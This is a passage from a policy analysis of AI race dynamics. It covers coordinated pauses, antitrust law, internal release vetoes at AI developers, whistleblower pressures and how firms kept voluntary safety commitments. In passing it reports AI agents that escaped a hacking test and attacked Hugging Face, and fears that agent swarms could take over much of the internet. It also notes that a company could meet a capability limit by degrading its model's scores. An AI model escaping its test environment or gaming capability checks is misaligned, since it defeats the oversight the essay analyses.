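If enough customers prefer the responsible company, the problem disappears. If being the only responsible company in the original game were worth 5 instead of 0, because careful buyers would switch to that company, each company would do better by being responsible whatever its rival did.

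Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks something like this already happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. Once a few had named a practice, he writes, other companies nearly always became much more interested in it. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers, and calls the process a "Race to the Top".

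This is plausible, since good researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. But the man making the claim is describing his own company's strategy, and he gives no figures. The mechanism also works only for practices that recruits and customers can see. Customers have good reason to pay for an agent that won't delete their files, but much less reason to pay extra for one that won't help a stranger start an epidemic, because nearly all of that benefit goes to other people.

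Amodei also admits that although a company can do more to raise other companies' standards when it is in the lead, being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

#### What if there are more than two companies?

Suppose there are five companies and a single defector ruins the outcome for the rest. With the original payoffs, each company still needs to be more than two-thirds confident that all four rivals will cooperate. If it treats their decisions as independent, it needs about 90% confidence in each rival, since 0.9 to the fourth power is about 0.66.

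Adding competitors may not always weaken the norm, since one careless company with a weak model might do the others little harm, and companies that watch each other will tend to move together. But in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five usually makes disaster more likely. They conclude that the most helpful way to change the number of teams would be to encourage mergers, though competition authorities would probably not welcome this.

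### Attempts to coordinate

Askell and colleagues proposed four strategies in 2019:

- **Correct mistaken beliefs.** Companies may think their interests conflict more than they do, or not realise that rivals share their worries.
- **Work together on shared problems.** They could create common benchmarks or datasets for safety research, which would also show each company what the others are working on.
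- **Open up to oversight.** Companies could increase their openness a little at a time, each step depending on the last, so that nobody risks much at any one point.
- **Reward high standards.** Social, economic and legal incentives can all change the payoffs.

Experience in other industries suggests that the last two need enforcement. After reviewing earlier research, Askell and colleagues report that experts generally consider the US nuclear industry's self-regulation more successful than the chemical industry's. The nuclear industry's body inspects plants and has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose real penalties. The chemical industry's programme has no such arrangement.

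#### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed plan for stopping together comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. As Felstead describes it, the plan has five steps:

1. Testers check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
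5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the developers have defined.

In the two-company game, this raises *b*, because when one developer stops, the other does too. One drawback is that a failed test now delays every developer, so they all have a reason to hope that nobody tests too thoroughly. A company might also welcome a pause triggered by its rival's failure if it can use the time to catch up.

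Anthropic endorsed the general idea in June 2026. According to Felstead, its research institute wrote that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

#### The calls of September 2026

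Around 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
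2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones go wrong. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, though he was not asking anyone to stop training models. The 2023 open letter had been fairly vague about what researchers would do with the extra time, and his argument is a reasonable answer.

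Other executives responded within about a day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

The quick response probably increased trust a little. But Altman promised to match only the first step, which requires a company to give up some privacy and slows it down very little. Neither company named a limit on how fast it would progress.

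Critics objected that the request for an exemption from competition law came from the industry itself. Karpf accepted that commercial races are dangerous, but doubted that the industry should police itself, least of all under a plan from the leading company. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. The Trump administration also criticized it, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out.

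The critics are right that a joint slowdown could benefit the leading companies even if those companies' fears are sincere, but whether it did would depend on the terms. A limit that applies only to the most capable models would give smaller companies time to catch up. A limit on how fast any company may improve would preserve the leaders' advantage, as would safety requirements that only a rich company could afford to meet.

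#### OpenAI's shared thresholds

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out the two main principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

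OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ". Suppose a model gives the next three words in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric average is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. A better model would give the same words higher probabilities and so have a lower perplexity.

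Perplexity is a doubtful basis for a safety limit, although it is easy to measure and models can't reach a perfect score on it as they can on an exam. Reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model a much more capable hacker without making it any better at predicting text, so of two models with the same perplexity, one could be much more dangerous than the other. Companies would also have to use the same test passages and keep them out of their training data. And a company could stay under a limit by making its model predict slightly worse, which is much easier than making it predict better.

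OpenAI argues that careful companies need shared rules to avoid being left behind, and says its own September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But according to Constantin, the proposal does not set the first limit, although it says that limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It also doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those parts, the proposal does little to change companies' incentives, and a company that already expected its rivals to cheat has no new reason to expect otherwise.

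### Competition law

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

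Felstead shows how the legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment:

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Weakness as a safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failure still limits another's output | It depends on every important company signing |
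| Companies formally agree to pause together | High | Companies may be too afraid of lawsuits to join |
| A law requires companies to stop at certain thresholds | Mostly disappears | Congress has to pass it |

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. A court might also reject safety as a defence. When an association of engineers argued in an earlier case that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the agreement. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

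On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's call became public, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs allege an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, one "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

The complaint relies on the executives' own statements. It contains no leaked documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow legal waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers argue that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky and went ahead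 anyway.

These are only allegations, and public support for slowing down is not the same as an agreement to do it. But the law is awkward here, because announcing one's intentions is a good way to build trust, and this lawsuit treats such announcements as evidence of an agreement.

Some lawyers think the companies have more freedom to cooperate than they claim. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes already allow joint safety work, with different degrees of legal protection. This is easier to believe about sharing test methods or research on safeguards, which doesn't limit any company's output, than about agreeing when to release a model.

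The uncertainty can be reduced without a general exemption, which Felstead opposes too. An earlier article for Lawfare proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission state in guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. However, guidance would not stop private lawsuits or bind state attorneys general.

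No official in the EU can grant a waiver like the one Amodei wants, because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Constantin notes that, among standards agreed between competitors, the EU has since written comparable protection only for those on sustainability.

### Checking that rivals comply

Even a legal agreement would need some way to catch cheating quickly. In the repeated version of the game where a company gets 12 for cutting corners alone, if its rival notices the cheating after one round, cooperation can last as long as there is at least a 25% chance of another round each time. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the cheating company gets 12 twice, and the necessary chance rises to 50%.

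A company can train a model for months without outsiders knowing, so waiting for its release would be far too slow. Amodei therefore treats embedded evaluators as the key step. Constantin reports that evaluators at Anthropic get a desk, a badge and a work laptop, and that they may publish their findings. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

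Evaluators could also ease the conflict between trust and secrecy in the race model. They can tell rivals that a company is keeping its promises without revealing how capable its unreleased models are. But if every developer published its perplexity scores, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki has already done for OpenAI, each would know how close its rivals were. It would be safer to give unreleased models' scores to an auditor who announces only whether a company has stayed below the limit.

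Inspectors at one company can't find out what another is doing. Inspection therefore has to cover every company near the frontier, including those in countries that may refuse to admit inspectors.

### Rivalry with China

A common objection to any American slowdown is that China would not join in. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks opposed a regulator for AI, arguing that it would make models queue for approval and "handicap the U.S. relative to China". Amodei shares part of this concern. He wants to keep restrictions on exports to China, and wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This makes the conditional offer the institute made in June seem less likely to lead to a pause.

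The objection is much stronger against a halt than against a modest slowdown. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead. If they stop completely, a Chinese developer that keeps its pace will catch up in eight months. If they slow to three-quarters of their former speed, they lose a quarter of a month of their lead every month, so the lead lasts 32 months. The Chinese developer might also slow down, since it would have less new American research to copy. A country with no lead has much less room to slow down, and nobody knows exactly how large the American lead is.

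Treating the race as a struggle between nations can also make it more dangerous. In the race model, enmity is how bad a team thinks it would be for another to succeed. With five teams that know each other's capabilities, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 45% to 67%. A company that thinks a rival government's success would be terrible may be right, but it will accept more risk to prevent it. Askell and colleagues also warn that hostile talk about AI development can become self-fulfilling.

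Cooperation with China could begin with a smaller step than a pause. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline limits nobody's progress and requires no inspections, so neither country risks much by trying it. It also fits the advice of Askell and colleagues to build openness gradually, although reporting an accident after it happens is a much weaker commitment than agreeing to hold back a model to prevent one. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has gone further and called for an international body that could slow AI development, though only if governments gave it the power.

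## Who inside a company can stop a release

When competition pushes a company to release a model early, holding the model back depends on someone inside having the authority to block the release. Very few employees have that authority, although many can object.

### How a decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the route for a model that might have dangerous abilities:

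1. Staff test the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards, they describe these and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest changes.
3. The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains.
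4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group cannot veto decisions or "filibuster" them. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair and can decide without it. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the chief executive has the final say, subject to the board, on both applying the safety rules and changing them.

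There is a reasonable case for this, since somebody has to decide and a group that could stall forever might do so for bad reasons. But it leaves the board as the only real check on the chief executive, and the board depends on what other people tell it. Suppose testers find a serious problem, and each of the three handovers between them and the board has an 80% chance of conveying how urgent it is. The board will then learn of the urgency only 51% of the time. If the testers could also report directly to the board's committee, and this worked 80% of the time independently of the official route, the figure would rise to 90%.

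A warning can stall low in a company's hierarchy, as happened in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, says the company's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a hacking test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The public doesn't know whether anyone told the board's committee about the earlier escapes.

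In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This could bring safety work closer to the people building the models, but it could also leave fewer people whose main job is to report unwelcome findings.

### The committee with a veto

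When OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its four leaders included Sam Altman, the chief executive. After a 90-day review, OpenAI made the committee's governance independent. Altman left the committee, and the computer scientist Zico Kolter became its chair.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained more power when the company restructured in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public mission as well as shareholders. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can halt a release. When the corporation's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider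 only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in an interview published by Fortune (2025) that its concerns also include ordinary products, such as a chatbot that damages people's mental health.

The main weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that Kolter was for a long time the only director who served on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and that two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. It also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has any staff. In September, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who had evaluated frontier models for the US government, to its board and to the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment seems to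 satisfy a requirement for a second independent director like Kolter.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that such a body can delay a release. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He added that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had objected.

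This is encouraging, but the public doesn't know when or why the committee made the two requests. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's leaders respect the committee, or that it asked for delays only when they were fairly willing to wait. Outsiders could tell which only if the committee asked to delay a release that the leaders badly wanted. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra provides little evidence either way, since it is unclear which body inside the company made that decision.

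### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (2024 policy) | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal safety councils approve the response to a dangerous ability; Google's management runs the launch |
| Who can overrule them | The nonprofit's safety committee and board | The board | Google's senior management and Alphabet's board |
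| Who chooses the board | The nonprofit's directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority | Alphabet's shareholders |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an executive who oversees its safety policy. The 2024 policy required the officer and the chief executive to decide together, which gave the officer something close to a veto and more power than OpenAI's advisory group has. But the officer is also an insider. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder with a strong interest in the company's success.

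Anthropic's 2024 policy, much of which the company has since rewritten, required the two to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they did not need the Trust's consent. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Their main power is to elect directors, who can replace the chief executive. This could change how the company behaves over a year or two, but it is poorly suited to stopping a launch that is days away. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

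Google DeepMind has no equivalent of the nonprofit or the Trust. Its 2025 framework named several internal councils, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence, that might approve a plan when a model approached a dangerous level of ability. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. Its safety councils can therefore delay a model only while Google's management supports them.

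Neither company has a clear counterpart to Kolter's testimony. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview for reasons outside its scaling policy, so that case doesn't show whether the officer, the board or the Trust could have forced the decision.

### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft later cited GPT-4 as an example of a model reviewed this way.

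In late 2022, before GPT-4's public launch, Microsoft tested the model on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet drawing on an investigation by the New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting where Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in India and confirmed it only after the New Yorker's investigation was published.

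The test was probably not very dangerous. Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, testified that the model did not present a huge risk. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". She was right, because most of the models a company reviews are fairly safe, and staff who learn that they can skip the review for those may skip it for a dangerous one too.

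The joint board also lacked a practical way to enforce its decisions. Microsoft already had the model, so it could start the test without waiting for the board. A veto is much stronger if the software that launches a model won't run until the reviewers have approved the release.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this. But almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

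Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI after its board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, said that the directors had not acted because of any specific disagreement about safety. The removal still matters for releases, because directors can't review a decision properly if they don't trust the person describing it to them. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed Altman, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

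The dispute returned to public view in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former directors criticised Altman's honesty in sworn testimony. The Piedmont Exedra, a local Californian news site, reports that three witnesses in one day, including a director who had voted to fire him, suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

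The crisis showed that legal power over a company has little effect if the staff will leave rather than accept its use. Many employees had a lot of money at stake in equity they expected to sell soon. The board also gave them little explanation, so the outcome doesn't prove that staff would revolt against a well-explained decision about safety. The committee's present power may be easier to use, since delaying one model is a much smaller step than firing a popular chief executive.

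### Why safety staff resigned

William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, resigned in early 2024 after losing confidence in its leadership. He describes a partial success in changing the company's Preparedness Framework, whose first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a system it knew to be at the Critical level. A senior executive asked him, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release High or Critical systems unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted one.

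He was still uncomfortable that the chief executive could override the advisory group, and he saw no clear role for outsiders. By the time he published his account, many or all of the people who had spoken up with him had also left. Their departures weakened the process they had helped to improve, as resignations in protest usually do.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

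Two researchers who left AI companies in February 2026 gave quite different reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse the company of any particular unsafe release. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company a reason to manipulate its users.

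Resignations are fairly weak evidence about any single model. People leave for several reasons at once, and those who think the company is behaving well rarely write publicly about leaving. Detailed accounts like Saunders' are more useful because others who were present can dispute them.

### What employees can do

An employee who thinks a release is unsafe can report it internally, refuse to work on it, or warn the public.

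OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a suspected violation, and the company promises to track and investigate these reports. Staff can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. Access to these summaries helps because it is hard to object to a decision without knowing what the testers found. But reports of violations still go to the company whose decision the employee is questioning.

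Refusing to work on a launch is mostly effective when many employees do it together, because a company can replace one engineer but not several hundred. Google employees helped end the company's work on Project Maven this way, and OpenAI's staff used the same power in 2023 to bring Sam Altman back as chief executive. Collective refusal is probably the strongest veto inside an AI company, although employees won't necessarily use it for safety.

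People who warn publicly often risk retaliation or financial loss. The OpenAI employees who complained in 2024 about the rushed testing of GPT-4o spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to the Sun Journal's version of the story. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's case against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

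#### The non-disparagement terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Saunders writes that those who refused risked losing vested equity (shares they had already earned), which could be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI also kept the terms secret from current staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, declined to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result.

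After journalists revealed the terms, Altman apologised and said he had not known about them. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the agreements. The next month, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on AI companies to stop using such terms and to let staff raise concerns with the public when internal channels fail.

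Saunders explains how the terms could have damaged release decisions. OpenAI could have fired a member of the advisory group who objected to a launch, then threatened her equity to stop her from telling the public or the government why. Her former colleagues might have learned to keep quiet, so the agreements could have weakened the group even if OpenAI never enforced one.

Anthropic promised in its 2024 policy that non-disparagement terms would not prevent staff from raising safety concerns, and some countries and states legally protect whistleblowers. Neither measure removes the financial incentive not to object. If cancelling a release would cut the value of the company's shares by 5%, an employee who holds $2 million of them would lose $100,000 by objecting successfully.

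### Can a safety team on the payroll be independent?

That incentive is a large part of the case against relying on internal safety teams. The company pays and promotes them, and can reassign them. Saunders thinks that even people without much money at stake can lose their objectivity, because it is hard to spend years making something safe and then think clearly about how it might still go wrong. He wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in any decision that risks disaster. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that a private company should not make such decisions at all. He notes that some users responded to OpenAI's announcement by promising to switch to Anthropic.

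One argument for leaving the decision to insiders is that only they know enough about a model in time to stop its release. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. They can watch a model throughout its training, while Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. An outside body that had to start from scratch would either delay every model for months or approve models it didn't understand.

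Inside knowledge is a good reason to have insiders look for the danger, but a weaker reason to let them decide what to do about it, because it doesn't guarantee good judgement. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had better information than anyone outside the company, and they let the test continue.

A company could sensibly let many insiders stop a release but require someone without a financial stake to approve restarting it. The obvious drawback is false alarms. If each of 200 safety employees wrongly stopped a release once every ten years, the company would face 20 unnecessary stops a year. Stops would therefore have to be short, and reviewers would have to assess the evidence within days. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has the legal power to act as the reviewer, but part-time directors would struggle to work that quickly without their own technical staff.

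## Public promises and how well they were kept

People outside an AI company can't veto a release, but they can hold the company to its public promises. In principle, the company states what it will do, outsiders check whether it did, and if it didn't, it loses the trust of customers, staff, governments and rivals. This fails if the promise is too vague to break, if the company withholds the evidence, or if none of these groups cares about the broken promise.

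Concern for reputation is much more likely to make a company keep an inexpensive promise than an expensive one. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of being caught if it breaks a promise, and would lose $100 million in business if caught. Its expected loss from breaking the promise is $50 million, so it should publish a promised safety report that costs $1 million. But if it promised a pause that would cost $2 billion, it would save money by breaking the promise even if everyone found out. Some executives will keep their word anyway, but companies are probably more likely to break expensive promises.

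### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, had 16 signatories at first and 20 later.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
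|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders for weapons, cyber, loss of control, societal and national security risks | Risk assessment before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| Stopping | No specific duty | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risks below the company's thresholds |
| Publishing | Reports on capabilities, limits and safety tests for significant new models | A safety framework by February 2025, and openness about how the company applies it |

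The other White House commitments include protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws and labelling AI-generated content. None of the eight specifies a test result that should stop a release.

The Seoul commitments come much closer to the 2019 duty to abandon an unsafe project. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They would continue only if they judged that the remaining risk would be below those thresholds. In the extreme, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its model has crossed them, so it can keep the promise by setting a high threshold.

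### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments. It used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13%. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitment. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

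A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, though the company may still have acted on the commitment. Only one of the eight commitments requires public reports, and a company has good reason to keep its weight security private, since the details could help thieves. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

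High scores can be misleading too. The commitment to label AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92%, partly because half of the companies made no image, video or audio models and passed automatically. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

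Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time. If they had answered at random, with "yes" about as common as in the final results, they would have agreed about half the time. So the indicators' wording left a lot to judgement, and small differences between companies' scores don't mean much.

The scores also don't measure whether the promise changed anything. A company that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 gets the same point as one that started because of its promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that, after six months, signatories publish a report on what they did for each commitment, which would help to distinguish these cases.

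### Checking the Seoul commitments

The simplest check is whether a signatory published a safety framework. METR's December 2025 comparison covered frameworks from twelve of the 20 signatories (60%). Only six of the twelve set conditions for halting both development and deployment, although the Seoul text covers both. So fewer than a third of the signatories had clearly written down the most demanding part of their promise.

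Elon Musk's company xAI technically met its deadline by publishing a draft safety framework in February 2025, as the Paris summit opened, but the draft applied only to models not yet in development. The company promised a final version within three months, missed that date and finished it in August.

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. The criteria set a much higher standard than the Seoul commitments do, so a low score doesn't by itself mean that a company broke its promise. But the low scores do show that a company could say it had a framework without putting much in it.

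### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is broader. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Scores use the US grade-point scale, in which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
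| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | – | F |

Of the eight companies graded both times, four received lower grades the second time and only Meta received a higher one. The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain danger levels. This finding is more direct evidence of how well companies kept their promises than the grades are.

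The grades combine promises, disclosure and conduct. For example, the reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, which has little to do with whether it tests its models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. Three of the four failed, so not answering may explain some of the gap in grades. The institute also campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and several reviewers share its worries. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their weights and let customers add their own controls.

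eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use, but the index may still influence what companies do. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies showed almost no interest in the survey at first, whereas five of the nine completed the latest one. Those five presumably expect people to read the grades, though filling in a questionnaire is one of the easiest ways to respond.

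### Late and missing system cards

Anyone can easily check a promise to publish safety results by comparing the date a developer released a model with the date it published the results. In 2025, three leading developers released important models without a system card, which Google and xAI call a model card.

| Model | Release | Public safety report | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | 16 April, 22 days later | The release was experimental |
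| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | No system card; some test results in May | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | 20 August, 42 days later | No official explanation; an adviser said the company had tested for dangerous abilities |

Google's reply is weak, because it offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers at launch and to free users within days, and calling a model experimental does not reduce the harm it can do. The first model card was also short. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google answered that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model. That may well be true, but the public had no report to judge it by for three weeks.

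OpenAI had a better argument, since stronger models than GPT-4.1 were already available. The version of the White House commitments that OpenAI signed covers models more powerful than any "currently released" ones, and gives GPT-4 as an example. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what "currently" means. If it refers to July 2023, the promise covered GPT-4.1. If it refers to the day of each release, a company that stays slightly behind the leader never has to report on its models. The version that companies signed in September avoids this problem by comparing each new model with the company's own best.

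xAI never signed the White House commitments, but it did sign the Seoul ones, which call for openness about risk assessment. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it over Grok 4, and one of them called the launch reckless. This is how people defend a norm, although nobody outside xAI knows whether the criticism produced the card.

Since then, at least the leading companies have published their reports more promptly. Google published a model card alongside Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI issued a long system card with GPT-6 Astra. The improvement is partly due to a California law that now requires such reports. The content remains uneven. Future of Life Institute reviewers graded companies on sharing information and gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and xAI a D.

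### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what this would involve if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready:

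1. Anthropic would first try temporary measures that gave the same level of protection.
2. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. If the problem was the risk of theft, it would delete the weights.
3. It would pause the training of any equally capable model until the necessary security was in place.

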